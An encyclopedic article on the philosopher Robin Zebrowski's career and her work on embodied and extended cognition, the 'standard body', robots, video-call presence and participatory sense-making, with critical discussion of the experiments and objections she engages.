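# Robin Zebrowski: career and work on bodies, minds and artificial intelligence

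## Education, post at Beloit College and teaching

Robin L. Zebrowski is a professor of cognitive science at Beloit College, a small liberal arts college in Wisconsin, where she chairs the cognitive science program. Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists, linguists and neuroscientists. Zebrowski works on the philosophical side of the field, writing about what having a body contributes to having a mind, and what that means for robots, chatbots and people with implants or prostheses. She co-wrote *Great Philosophical Objections to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a history of the arguments against building a machine with human-level intelligence.

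### From Rutgers to Oregon

Zebrowski says she fell into AI by accident. In *Embracing the Mad Science of Machine Consciousness*, a January 2024 essay on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), she recalls studying psychology and philosophy at Rutgers University in the mid-1990s. The two departments seemed to her "totally blended" around the Center for Cognitive Science. Her teachers taught psychology with the philosophical theories behind it, and philosophy with the data. In that setting, AI was a way to test theories of mind. If researchers built a machine based on a theory and got something like a human mind, they would learn what minds are. If they failed, they would at least narrow the options, since the failure might mean that minds are not computational systems or that the researchers had used the wrong materials or structures.

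Consciousness had little place in this program. Zebrowski kept the handouts from a 1996 seminar called "What is Cognitive Science" and quotes a passage from them that goes back to Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading defender of the view that thinking is computation over symbols. Pylyshyn expected that a mature science of mind would very likely have to give up categories such as "voluntary" and "conscious". Zebrowski's later complaint that AI has forgotten its philosophical history draws on these years.

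Around 1999 Zebrowski wrote what she calls her first MA thesis, on chatbots, in a philosophy and AI program that has since closed. She wanted to work out where chatbots belong, alongside living things, in the evolutionary story of intelligence. She now calls the thesis "almost certainly naïve".

Zebrowski earned her doctorate in philosophy at the University of Oregon, in a department with a very different idea of the mind. The university's *Placement Services and Success* record dates her PhD to the academic year 2008–2009, and PhilPeople's *University of Oregon Department of Philosophy* directory dates it to 2009. Mark Johnson advised her dissertation, "We Are Plastic: Human Variability and the Myth of the Standard Body". He and the linguist George Lakoff had written *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), which, according to the University of Oregon's *Mark Johnson* page, is about how philosophy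 changes once philosophers take seriously the ties between bodily experience and meaning, concepts and language.

By her last years as a doctoral student, Zebrowski had moved far from the Rutgers handouts. In a 2008 article in the *Journal of Mind and Behavior*, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, she argued that a second generation of cognitive scientists, among them Lakoff, Johnson and the philosopher Andy Clark, was overturning much of what Noam Chomsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had established. The newer group had the same project but took evolution into account, and she traced its roots to American pragmatists such as William James and John Dewey. She had begun to publish on altered bodies in 2006, and the "standard body" of her dissertation title comes from that work.

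### The post at Beloit

Zebrowski's first position after her doctorate was an assistant professorship in cognitive science at Beloit College, where she is now a full professor. She holds a joint appointment in philosophy, psychology and computer science. The college created the position to support those disciplines and a cognitive science program that was then fairly new. Beloit's *Faculty* list for cognitive science also includes two faculty members in mathematics and computer science and a philosopher, Matthew Tedesco. Most of the program's staff therefore come from other departments, and Zebrowski is the only one with a title in cognitive science.

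Her teaching spans the same fields. According to Beloit College, she has taught "Artificial Intelligence in Fact and Fiction", "Minds, Brains, and Bodies" for philosophy, and "Memory and Cognition" for psychology. She has recently taught introductory philosophy through Ted Chiang's short stories, and before that through the television comedy *The Good Place*. She also wrote the chapter on technology in *Philosophy for Girls* (2020), a book for beginners edited by Melissa Shew and Kimberly Garchar, who also earned their doctorates at Oregon.

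### Embodied, embedded, extended, enactive

Zebrowski describes her research as work on 4E cognition, a family of views on which thinking is embodied, embedded in an environment, extended into tools and enacted through action. These views oppose the picture of the mind as a program that runs in the brain, takes in data from the senses and sends commands to the muscles. For example, a cook who lays out ingredients in the order of the recipe can see what comes next instead of having to remember it. A psychologist who studied only the cook's brain would miss part of how the cook keeps track of the recipe.

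*Embodiment* is the dependence of thought on having a particular kind of body in a physical world. Lakoff and Johnson's best-known evidence for it is ordinary speech. People say that prices rise and temperatures fall, although neither has a height. According to Lakoff and Johnson, people learn to link quantity with height in childhood, by watching piles get taller as someone adds to them, and then use what they know about up and down to reason about quantity. A creature without our posture or gravity might reason about quantity differently.

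The *extended mind* is the bolder claim that tools outside the skull can be literal parts of a person's mind. Clark and David Chalmers made it in a short paper of that name in 1998. Their central case is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and sets off. Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls the address and sets off. Clark and Chalmers hold that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, and that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook. Their argument rests on what philosophers now call the parity principle, that we should count a process in the world as cognitive if we would count it as cognitive had it happened in the head. They add conditions so that not every reference book qualifies. Otto always has the notebook with him, can get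 at its contents easily, trusts them without checking, and endorsed them at some earlier time.

*Enactivism* starts from life instead of tools, and holds that a mind arises in the activity of a self-maintaining agent for whom things in its surroundings matter. Someone who comes in from the snow notices the kettle at once, because a human body has to stay warm to survive. A thermostat in the same kitchen also responds to the cold, but nothing is at stake for it if the room freezes.

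These ideas share a label but are not fully compatible. Clark and Chalmers's argument is functionalist. It holds that something is a belief because of the job it does, whatever it is made of, which in principle leaves room for a mind made of silicon. Enactivists deny that the job can be separated from the living body that needs it done, and many defenders of embodiment think the details of flesh and posture shape even the most abstract thought. Anyone who uses all four Es to think about machines, as Zebrowski does, has to decide at some point which of them to rely on most.

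### Cyborg Brains and Hybrid Minds

Zebrowski teaches these ideas to undergraduates in "Cyborg Brains and Hybrid Minds", which Beloit cross-lists with Critical Identities Studies. She explained in *Syllabus Showcase* (April 2019), a teaching series on the same APA blog, that she designed it early in her time at Beloit as a course without prerequisites that would attract students. She wanted them to see why the questions about embodiment and extension excite people, and how many disciplines it takes to answer them, rather than to lay a foundation of canonical works.

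Zebrowski's teaching method is to make every student uncomfortable at some point. Biology students have to read the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, and philosophy students have to read neuroscience. She tells the class that she struggles with some of the texts herself. She almost never lectures, and she bases grades on many kinds of work, including short papers, a book review and ten-minute presentations on "cyborgs in the news", so that students with different skills can each do well at something.

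The Spring 2018 schedule opens with a BBC article on tools as temporary body parts, followed by two meetings on Clark and Chalmers and then two survey chapters on situated cognition. The main text is Clark's *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), the only book students had to buy. In it, Clark argues that humans have always merged with their tools and that electronic implants continue that practice.

In mid-February the class turns to laboratory and surgical work on prostheses. Birgitta Rosén and colleagues stroked five amputees' hidden arm stumps and a visible robotic hand at the same time, and the amputees began to feel the touch in the robotic hand. Todd Kuiken, Paul Marasco and colleagues studied amputees after surgeons had rerouted their remaining arm nerves to the chest. When someone touched the skin there, the patients felt a touch on the missing hand. Miguel Nicolelis and John Chapin describe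 how signals from electrodes in monkeys' brains can drive a robot arm. After the spring-term visit to the college museum, the class turns to a study by Valeria Petkova and Henrik Ehrsson, who fitted volunteers with headsets that showed the view from a mannequin's head. When the researchers touched both bodies at the same time, the volunteers came to feel that the mannequin's body was their own.

These experiments are good evidence that a few minutes of matched sight and touch can shift the brain's sense of where the body ends, but none of them shows that a belief or a memory can sit outside the head. Someone who thinks all cognition happens in the brain can accept every result, since on that view the brain redraws the boundary. The students still have only Otto and the parity principle to support the stronger thesis that the mind itself extends beyond the head.

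Beloit has a teaching museum, the Logan Museum of Anthropology. Dan Bartlett, then its curator of exhibits and education, read Clark and Chalmers to choose objects for the course that would make students think differently about tools. In the most physical exercise of the course, held most years, the class spends an afternoon on the lawn throwing spears with an atlatl, a stick with a hook at one end that lengthens the thrower's arm. Zebrowski connects this to the "I can" of Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French phenomenologist, who held that people first meet the world as a field of things they are able to do. A student holding the atlatl finds a distant target within reach. The exercise teaches embodiment very well, but it doesn't settle whether the atlatl is part of the student's mind.

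From there the readings move toward culture and politics. The students have already read "All Technology Is Assistive," in which the designer Sara Hendren questions the habit of calling only disabled people's devices assistive. In March they study Stelarc, a performance artist who attaches machinery to his own body, and read a magazine report on a device that lets blind people see with the tongue. Zebrowski scheduled a visit from Clark for early April, with two class meetings on the last chapters of his book and a public evening lecture. The next two meetings cover Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto." Haraway uses the cyborg for feminist ends, as a figure for people who do not fit the old divisions between human and animal or between organism and machine. The class then reads Harlan Lane's "Do Deaf People Have a Disability?", followed by N. Katherine Hayles on what it means to be posthuman. The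 last assigned text, among the oldest, is the 1960 paper in which Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" for a human altered to survive in space.

The sequence is more closely related to her dissertation than the course title suggests. Zebrowski reports that students tend to arrive with the mistaken belief that there is one way bodies ought to be, and leave with a wider view of what bodies are. That belief is the "myth of the standard body" again, and the course includes Hendren and Lane to challenge it.

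### The case for a mind in the head

Only one reading on the schedule, "Why the Mind Is Still in the Head" by the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, is a direct critique of the extended mind. The class was to discuss it on 23 April, more than two weeks after Clark's visit. One meeting so late in the term is little time for the most influential objection in the literature, and Zebrowski cautioned students that they would "almost certainly not get to all of these readings". But she ran the course as a discussion, so students may well have raised the objection long before then.

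Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and Chalmers of wrongly inferring that Otto's notebook is part of his thinking from the fact that it interacts closely with his brain. They compare the kidneys, which filter blood only because the heart pumps it to them. The two organs constantly depend on each other, but nobody concludes that filtration takes place in the heart. Showing that cognition extends into the notebook would first require an account of what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa offer one, and the notebook does not meet its criteria. They say thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas ink marks mean something only because people agree to read them a certain way. Human memory also has characteristic patterns that a notebook lacks, such as the tendency to recall the first and last items on a list best.

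Clark usually replies that he never claimed that contact with a brain makes an object think. A single neuron doesn't think either. The question is whether the neuron, or the notebook, belongs to a larger system that does. Close coupling matters because it lets the notebook do for Otto what stored memory does for Inga. Memory doesn't require the quirks of human recall, since a Martian without them would still remember things. People also sometimes think with conventional symbols entirely in the head, as when someone pictures overlapping circles to solve a logic puzzle, so something can be part of a thinking process even if its meaning comes from convention.

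The reply seems to succeed against any rule that would exclude the outside world from the mind in advance, but it does less to show that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. The two sides disagree about how finely to describe memory. Both Otto and Inga have memory if it is described coarsely, as information that a person stores and later acts on, but only Inga does if it is described as experimental psychologists describe it, with its particular errors and rates of forgetting. Adams and Aizawa can fairly ask what a science of memory would discover if it had to include notebooks. Clark can answer that belief is an everyday notion, which people apply by looking at what someone does and never by measuring recall curves. Neither side has found an experiment that would settle the matter. The outcome doesn't affect the prosthetics studies, since Adams and Aizawa don't dispute that the felt limits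 of a body can move.

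## Human bodies, cyborgs and robots

Zebrowski first criticized the idea of a correct human body in "Altering the Body," published in the *International Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2006. Some bioethicists were then warning that implants, genetic changes and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might alter human nature. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Zebrowski examined what bioethicists working in policy had written about biotechnology, found their notions of human nature vague and contradictory, and argued that these notions rely on a "standard body" that all humans allegedly share.

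### The standard body

Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Critics say that a technology would damage human nature, and that this is a reason to restrict it.
2. To tell a damaging change from a harmless one, such as a dental filling, they need an account of what an unaltered human is like.
3. The account they use is a picture of a normal human body.
4. Human bodies have never matched one picture. They differ in their limbs, senses and size, and in how they age.
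5. The critics must therefore either count many existing people as departures from human nature or give up the picture. Without it, they cannot say which alterations go too far.

Zebrowski repeats the fourth step in *Mutual Incorporation, Intercorporeality, and the Problem of Mediating Systems* (2022), citing her dissertation, and adds that any talk of "the body" is metaphorical.

The cochlear implant is a good test of Zebrowski's diagnosis. A hearing aid makes sounds louder, whereas the implant, as Ochsner, Spöhrer and Stock explain in *Human, Non-Human, and Beyond*, takes over from hair cells that no longer work and sends signals to the brain. Few critics of enhancement would ban it, since they regard it as a treatment for deafness. If a surgeon gave a hearing adult a similar device that picked up ultrasound, many of the same critics would object, even though the two operations might use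 nearly the same electrodes and carry the same surgical risks. Zebrowski's diagnosis fits this case because the critics distinguish the operations by an idea of how well a human ear ordinarily hears. That idea also misdescribes some patients, since a child who was born deaf and grows up signing has not lost anything that the implant could restore.

The bioethicists' best answer is that a norm doesn't have to describe everyone. "Cats have four legs" stays true when one cat loses a leg, and a bioethicist can likewise say that humans hear within a certain range without claiming that every human does. The philosopher Christopher Boorse built a theory of health on this idea, defining health by how organs typically function in a species. This is a serious reply to the fourth step, because variation alone no longer refutes the norm. But it classes the exceptions as defects, which is the judgment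 Zebrowski wants the critics to defend. Such a norm also doesn't explain why nobody should hear more than is typical.

In *Human nature and enhancement*, Buchanan makes a related point without relying on bodily variation. He argues that people already judge human nature by their conception of the good and can find parts of it bad. He concludes that appeals to human nature obscure the debate and that better considerations can replace them. A bioethicist who accepted this could still oppose the ultrasound implant for reasons Zebrowski's argument does not address, such as the surgical risk or the possibility that employers would press workers to have it.

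Some opponents do not appeal to the body. In an interview with Tennant (2006) for *Christianity Today*, the bioethicist C. Ben Mitchell, who was worried about nanotechnology, said that to be human is to be an "imager of God," which he described as a status and not as shorthand for capacities such as reason or self-awareness. This view avoids relying on the standard body, but if being human doesn't depend on any capacity, it is hard to see how a device that only changes someone's capacities could threaten it.

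Technology enthusiasts can also rely on the idea of a standard body. Earle and Shew (2024), in *Cyborg-Technology Relations*, criticize the engineer Hugh Herr for saying that he sees broken technology instead of disability. They call this outlook "technoableism" because it presents devices as the redemption of disabled people, who are expected to want them and be grateful. Earle and Shew reserve the word "cyborg" for people who could not live significant parts of their lives without some technology in or on their bodies. They have some sympathy for Andy Clark's view that all humans are cyborgs, but they think it misses how such people live with their devices. They quote the poet Jillian Weise, whom they consider a cyborg even when her prosthetic leg is off. She feels nervous when she takes it off at night, because she lives alone and could not run from an intruder.

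According to Beloit College, Zebrowski moderated a launch of Shew's book *Against Technoableism* in Madison in September 2023. In June 2025 she joined Aaron Butler, David Gunkel and John Sullins at Eindhoven University of Technology for a symposium on brain chips and cyborgs that revisited "the bright-line argument." A bright line in this debate would be a boundary that no device should cross. The skull is an obvious candidate, but anyone who draws the line there has to explain why cochlear implants are acceptable.

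### Pragmatists, evolution and Brooks's robots

Treating variation as a defect also fits badly with evolutionary biology, since natural selection works on variation. The title of Zebrowski's 2008 article on evolution and the second generation of cognitive scientists, "Continuous sticktogetherations and somethingelsifications," comes from a parody of Herbert Spencer's definition of evolution that William James liked to repeat. According to *Embodied Mind, Embodied Meaning, Embodied Thought* in The Philosophers' Magazine, the older cognitive science assumed that nothing about the body as such shapes meaning, concepts or reason. The pragmatists, by contrast, started from an animal coping with its surroundings. In 1896 John Dewey discussed a child reaching for a candle. Psychologists called the light a stimulus and the reach a response, but Dewey objected that seeing is already an act, and that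 seeing and reaching guide each other.

Zebrowski found the same circle of perception and action in robotics. She argues in "In Dialogue With the World" (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2010) that embodied robotics has a "strict and remarkable parallel" with Maurice Merleau-Ponty's work and confirms his ideas about minds and bodies.

The roboticist in her subtitle is Rodney Brooks of MIT. Earlier robots such as Shakey, built at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, used an internal model of the room to plan a route before moving. From the mid-1980s, Brooks built robots without a detailed model, using layers of simple behaviors, each linking sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it toward distant places. All the layers ran at once, and the higher ones could override the lower.

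Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected soda cans from people's desks in this way. Its arm started to reach once the wheels had stopped turning, without a command from a central program, and its hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. Brooks summed up the approach by saying that the world is its own best model.

Merleau-Ponty held that perceiving is something a body does before anyone reflects on it. A visitor to a gallery steps back from a large painting until it looks right, without measuring the distance. The visitor moves in response to what they see, and their view changes as they move. Merleau-Ponty often called this exchange a dialogue with the world. He also discussed Schneider, a soldier with a brain injury who could scratch a mosquito bite but struggled to point to a part of his body when a doctor asked. If both movements relied on the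 same inner map of the body, Schneider should have managed both or neither.

The parallel holds well for the control of movement. Brooks denied that German philosophy had inspired his robots and said that he worked from engineering considerations alone, so the parallel is not simply a case of borrowing. His robots refute the strong claim that an agent must have a detailed inner model to get around a cluttered room, but they don't show how people do it. Other robots draw up detailed maps as they move, and they also navigate well. If a working robot confirmed a theory of human perception, these robots would confirm the theory that Zebrowski rejects. Deciding between the two theories requires evidence about humans, and Schneider's case bears on that question more directly than Herbert does. Zebrowski's conclusion that it is absurd to picture minds as isolated processors of symbols goes well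 beyond what the robots show.

Merleau-Ponty was also describing experience, and we can't tell from Herbert's success with soda cans whether Herbert experienced them. Lemmen (1996), at the University of Sussex, had already drawn on Dewey, Merleau-Ponty and Brooks to reject the division between mind and body. But Lemmen insisted that the living body "is not a machine," because it actively brings forth a world. On that view, a robot could reproduce the outward pattern of skilled movement and still lack what Merleau-Ponty's theory is about.

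### Human-shaped machines and Lem's robots

If thought depends on having a particular kind of body, a machine with a humanlike mind might need a humanlike body. Brooks reasoned this way in the 1990s when he began work on Cog, a robot with a head, a torso and arms. Zebrowski discussed anthropomorphism, humanoid embodiment and machine consciousness in the article *Fear of a Bot Planet* (2020). Anthropomorphism, which means attributing human capacities to things that lack them, makes the case for humanoid robots harder to test. A human shape might help a robot acquire humanlike concepts, but it also makes people more likely to think the robot has a mind, whatever is happening inside it. In later work Zebrowski turned to "sociomorphing," Johanna Seibt and colleagues' term for perceiving the social capacities that a robot actually has.

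Zebrowski's 2006 argument also applies to robots, since an engineer who wants to give a robot "the human body" has to choose which human body to copy. She stressed the variety of human bodies again in a 2020 chapter on *The Good Place*, whose dead characters still have bodies in the afterlife. According to PhilPeople, she writes in it that the many forms of human embodiment structure people's experiences, memories, thoughts and language.

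In *Artificial Instinct* (2021), Zebrowski proposes the robots of the Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem as a model case for AI. She observes that AI ethicists sometimes quote Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in serious scholarship as if they were real proposals, while Lem remains undervalued as a theorist who works through fiction. Asimov's best-known robots are human-shaped servants with rules built into their brains. Lem imagined stranger machines, such as those in his novel *The Invincible* (1964), in which a spaceship's crew meets swarms of tiny metal devices. None of the devices is intelligent on its own, but they gather into clouds and overwhelm far more sophisticated weapons. They have more in common with Brooks's simple robots than with Asimov's servants.

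### Meeting through a screen

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people could still think and talk with each other but no longer shared a room, which gave Zebrowski a new case to consider. She wrote "Mutual Incorporation" for the first academic event she had attended in person in more than two years. She recalls that people at first welcomed video calls as a way to recover some normal life, but that in the United States they soon demanded open classrooms, concerts and bars. Zebrowski takes this as a sign that the calls did not meet the same need as meeting in person, and asks what was missing.

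Her answer draws on *intercorporeality*, Merleau-Ponty's idea that people understand one another partly through a direct bodily responsiveness between them. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs adjust to each other's grip and pace without working out what the other intends. Thomas Fuchs and Hanne De Jaegher call the experience of such exchanges *mutual incorporation*. A blind man who feels the pavement at the tip of his cane incorporates the cane into his felt body, but this incorporation is one-way. It is mutual when two people dance, because each takes in the other. Zebrowski treats mutual incorporation as the felt side of participatory sense-making, in which meaning arises from an interaction and cannot be reduced to what each participant intends. Nörenberg, in *Mutual and Solidary Incorporation as elementary forms of Social cognition*, agrees that the concept helps to explain the bodily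 sense of dealing with another subject, but finds it less informative about sharedness and adds a second form, "solidary incorporation."

Video calls interfere with this responsiveness. People who look at each other's eyes on the screen are not looking into the camera, so they can't meet each other's gaze. Neither can be sure what the other is looking at. They don't sway or shift their weight together, and much of their gesturing happens outside the frame. Some people exaggerate their nods to compensate.

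Zebrowski draws on the philosopher Alva Noë's account of presence as something people achieve through skill. Someone looking at a tomato has a sense of its hidden back because they know how to move to see it. Much of that skill fails on a video call, since leaning to one side does not show any more of the other person. Noë also says that a carpenter's hammer has a "lively absence," because the carpenter relies on it without noticing it. Zebrowski calls Zoom a "dead presence," because it seems to put someone there with you while getting in the way of direct interaction. Designers of video calls try to hide the other person's absence, which a photograph makes obvious. She returned to the theme in a September 2025 talk at TU Dresden, "Presence-As-Absence and Intercorporeality."

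Noë is more relaxed about technology, and accepts that it widens the range of people and things that can be present to us. Zebrowski replies that people may someday become as skilled with Zoom as they are in a shared room, but that they almost certainly aren't yet, and that the present technology may not allow it. She suggests that a call might be a set of tools that each person operates separately, which together produce a model of an interaction, rather than a shared space. A defender of the extended mind could answer that the tools extend both minds into a common space. Zebrowski says this seems misguided to her, but leaves the argument for another occasion.

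Her article is conceptual, and the experiments she cites give her thesis uneven support. Kyle Reed and colleagues found that pairs of people whose movements were physically linked reached targets faster and more accurately than people working alone, even when they did not know they had a partner. Malika Auvray and colleagues put two blindfolded people in separate rooms. Each moved a cursor along a line and felt a tap on the finger whenever it met the other's cursor or a decoy. The participants mostly found each other, because two people who are both searching keep coming back to the same spot. These results are good evidence that people can achieve things by interacting that neither achieves alone. But Auvray's participants still responded to each other with far less contact than people have on a video call. So distance and mediation do not by themselves prevent mutual responsiveness, though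 the experiment does not show whether the participants felt anything like the "we" that interests Zebrowski.

The evidence from the pandemic is weaker. People had many reasons to want schools and bars open again, as Zebrowski partly concedes when she says the problem has many layers. Her claim that "everyone" wanted children back in classrooms is hard to reconcile with her view that bodies vary. For someone whose illness makes travel exhausting, the alternative to a video call may be no meeting at all. In *Exploring in-person*, written during the pandemic, Creamer and Hemenway reject the sharp division between "in person" and "virtual" because it limits what people count as being present. Zebrowski could accept much of this, since she grants that a call with a friend is better than isolation and does not think technologies of presence are beyond saving.

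Participants may also get different things from the same meeting. When someone drives a telepresence robot around an office, for example, colleagues have a moving body to respond to, while the driver has only a screen. The title of Zebrowski's other 2022 paper on the subject, "Dual Aspect Presence: Intercorporeality for Thee But Not for Me," suggests this kind of imbalance. In November 2023 she spoke on "You, Me, Spot, and Zoom" in ENSO, an online seminar series on enactive approaches to the mind. Spot is presumably Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, which has a body in the room but no person at the other end of a call.

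## Whether robots can take part in social understanding

A robot like Spot can already walk around a room full of people without bumping into them, and Zebrowski wants to know whether a robot could also work out with a person what a situation means. She explored this in two papers with Eli McGraw, who graduated from Beloit in 2020. In the first, "Autonomy and Openness in Human and Machine Systems" (2021), they complain that researchers on AI and machine consciousness often ignore social cognition, the ability to understand and deal with others. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, those who do address it tend to treat it as one more use of ordinary thinking. *Carving Up Participation* (2022) looks for a way to describe what the robot contributes. Zebrowski and McGraw are mainly interested in robots as a route to artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's,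 and less in companion robots.

### Two people in a hallway

Enactivists introduce participatory sense-making with the example of two people who meet in a narrow hallway. Both step to the same side to let the other pass, then both correct themselves at once and block each other again. Neither wants this, but for a few seconds their attempts to end it keep it going. What a step to the left means depends on what the other person has just done, and by the third collision it may have become a joke. In *Participatory Sense-Making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) argued that an interaction can take on a form of autonomy, so that it shapes what the participants do as well as resulting from it.

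Most older theories hold that social understanding happens in the observer's mind, using evidence the other person supplies. On one version, people work out what others believe and want, much as a scientist infers hidden causes. On another, they imagine being in the other's position and see what they would do. These theories can also explain the hallway example, since two people who each wrongly predict the other's next step will collide. The example therefore illustrates participatory sense-making but gives no reason to prefer it to the older theories. To provide one, Zebrowski and McGraw need cases in which a pair achieves something that its members can't achieve separately.

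Zebrowski and McGraw also need cases in which the participants differ. Their example is Zebrowski's dog, who steals things and then brings them into view so that someone will chase her. The angrier Zebrowski gets, the more the dog seems to enjoy running. Each frustrates the other's aims, and both keep playing. They think this appears to count as participatory sense-making, although they are wary of crediting the dog with a plan.

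### Experiments on pairs

Zebrowski cites their two main experiments in her article on video calls. The first, reported in *Haptically Linked Dyads* (Reed, Peshkin and colleagues, 2006), is about speed. Thirty students worked in pairs at a crank with a handle at each end. A curtain hid the partners from each other, and the researchers asked them not to speak. A projector showed a target on a disk attached to the crank, and the students had to turn the crank until a mark lay inside the target. They did this both alone and with a partner.

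Students working alone took 680 milliseconds on average. Pairs were 54.5 milliseconds faster than the average of their two members and 24.8 milliseconds faster than the quicker member working alone, so the gain did not come simply from the quicker student pulling the slower one along. The researchers doubled the crank's inertia for pairs, so sharing the load doesn't explain the gain. Partners pushed about twice as hard as they did alone, mostly against each other, and many felt that their partner was in the way. But in many pairs, one student came to do more of the speeding up and the other more of the braking, without discussion.

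Zebrowski and McGraw see this as a result that no individual can aim at. They add that the students did not know they had a partner, which would show that people can make sense of a situation together without noticing anyone else. But Reed and colleagues report that the students were aware of each other throughout. The experiment measured how long each movement took, so it also does not support Zebrowski and McGraw's further claim that pairs were more accurate. The division of labor is still good evidence that two people can settle into a strategy that neither planned.

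A follow-up that Zebrowski and McGraw do not cite comes closer to their question about robots. In *Haptic cooperation between people, and between people and machines* (2006), Reed, Peshkin and colleagues secretly replaced one partner with a motor. An accomplice stood at the other handle, and ten of the eleven participants believed they were working with that person. The motor pushed at the start of each movement and left the braking to the human, which should have made it easy to divide the work as human pairs did. None of the participants did, and they were only 5.8 milliseconds faster than when working alone. This is weak evidence against robots in general, since the motor replayed a recorded pattern of force and could not adjust to anyone. It does suggest that believing you have a partner isn't enough for this kind of cooperation, and that the partner has to respond.

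Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart studied responsiveness more directly in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (2009). Lenay and Stewart describe the experiment in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (2012). In each of ten pairs, the blindfolded partners searched for each other by touch along a 600-pixel line joined at the ends. Each participant could meet three things of the same size: the partner, a stationary object, and a "mobile lure" that copied the partner's movements exactly from 50 pixels away. The partner felt nothing when someone touched the lure. Participants had to click when they thought they had met their partner.

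| What the participant had touched | Share of all touches | Share of all clicks | Clicks relative to touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Mobile lure | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

Two-thirds of the clicks were correct because participants touched their partner much more often than they touched the lure. As the last column shows, once they had touched something that moved, they were no more likely to click for the partner than for the lure. Two partners who are both searching keep turning back to each other, whereas the lure only copies what the partner is doing elsewhere. Lenay and Stewart conclude that "the individuals fail whereas the collective action succeeds." Zebrowski and McGraw describe the participants as able to distinguish another person from a lure. That is true of the pairs' behavior, but neither participant could tell from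 the touches which was which.

### Whether interaction is part of understanding

Critics base their main objection on this gap between the pair and the individual. The enactive claim is stronger than the claim that interaction is useful. *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?* (de Jaegher, di Paolo and Gallagher, 2010) sets it out by distinguishing three roles an interaction might have: it can influence social understanding, make it possible, or be part of it. In a piano duet, the room's acoustics influence the performance, the tuner's work makes it possible, and the two people's playing is part of it. Critics accept that interaction has the first two roles but deny that it has the third.

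Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, state the objection well, although they reject its conclusion. A participant in Auvray's experiment who clicked at random times would have done about as well, because the partners spent so much of their time touching each other. Interaction brought the partners together but did not improve their judgments about whom they had met. Adams and Aizawa's objection to Otto's notebook has the same form, since they also deny that interacting closely with thinking makes something part of it.

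Lenay and Stewart tried to answer the objection by giving each object its own sound and asking participants afterwards which sound had been their partner's. Participants identified all three objects correctly in 75 percent of cases. But Froese and colleagues point out that participants could have done this just by noticing which moving object they heard most often. Their success might therefore be due more to the sounds than to the interaction.

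Froese and colleagues went back to identical touches and changed the instructions. They told 17 pairs that they were teams in a tournament and should help each other. The median player's clicks were now 92 percent correct, and a touch from the partner was nearly twice as likely to lead to a click as a touch from the lure. Both players clicked correctly in 131 trials, and only one did in 76. Players also rated how clearly they had experienced the other person on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 3.11 when both had clicked correctly and 2.75 when only one had. Players had taken turns more before the joint successes, with one moving while the other kept still. *The Feeling Is Mutual*, which reports a later experiment of the same kind, also linked the clarity of the experience to mutual recognition and found no such link when only one person recognized the other.

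Individual players could now tell the partner from the lure, which answers the point about random clicks. But these results don't establish that the interaction is part of the understanding, because an individualist would expect the same pattern. Taking turns gives each player better evidence that something is responding, and a brain could use that evidence in the way the older theories describe. One player in the tournament clicked correctly all eleven times but reported no experience of the partner on any of them, so skilled interaction does not guarantee a sense of someone's presence.

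Zebrowski and McGraw's advice to AI researchers doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. Even if interaction only makes social understanding possible, that is a good reason to develop and study robots as they interact with people instead of adding social skills at the end. The dispute matters more for their further claim that an interaction is a new autonomous system in addition to the two participants.

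### Autonomy and habits

That claim also requires the participants themselves to be autonomous. Engineers usually call a robot autonomous when it does its work without human intervention, but enactivists use the word for a system of processes that produce and sustain one another and would otherwise break down. A living cell makes the membrane that holds its chemistry together, and it falls apart if the chemistry stops. A robot vacuum cleaner can find its own charger, but its wheels and battery don't produce each other, and it can sit for a year with a flat battery and work as before once recharged. Zebrowski and McGraw say that robots and living things share very little autonomy in the enactive sense, and that no robot has it yet.

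The enactivists' definition does not mention species or materials. De Jaegher and her co-authors allow for social interaction with robots, provided that the robots are autonomous in the right sense. Zebrowski and McGraw ask how anything that isn't alive could meet that condition. The experiments make the question harder because, as Froese and colleagues note, Auvray's results are supported by computer models with simple simulated agents, which nobody thinks are alive. If these agents are making sense of things together, enactive autonomy isn't necessary. If they aren't, people who keep meeting on a line may not be either, and the experiment is weaker evidence for participatory sense-making than Zebrowski and McGraw suppose.

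Zebrowski and McGraw take their solution from a 2003 paper by Di Paolo, who asked whether a robot would need a metabolism for things to have meaning for it. He proposed that engineers could instead aim for a "way of life", meaning a set of habits. A habit has some of the features that enactivists find in living things. Someone who takes the same path to work every day becomes more likely to take it tomorrow, and an unused habit fades. A habit can even persist when it harms the body, as smoking does, so what it needs to continue is not simply what the body needs to survive. Zebrowski and McGraw compare this idea of habit to John Dewey's.

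Researchers have begun to build machines along these lines. Safron, Hipólito and Clark (2023), in *Bio A.I*, describe a robot controller by Woolford and Egbert that strengthens or weakens patterns of movement depending on how well they support the robot's wider coordination, without an outside score to maximize. They also report that Egbert and Barandiaran's robots spontaneously formed an organized set of habits, so self-sustaining habits are technically feasible.

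It is less clear that a robot with such habits would have anything at stake. An engineer could save a copy of the habits and restore them after they faded, and the robot would keep working in the meantime. Di Paolo's defenders can reply that people also care about many things unrelated to staying alive. A violinist who can no longer play has suffered a real loss. But the violinist was a living creature with concerns before she took up the violin. Her case shows that habits can add to what matters in a life, but not whether they could make anything matter to a machine that had no concerns to begin with.

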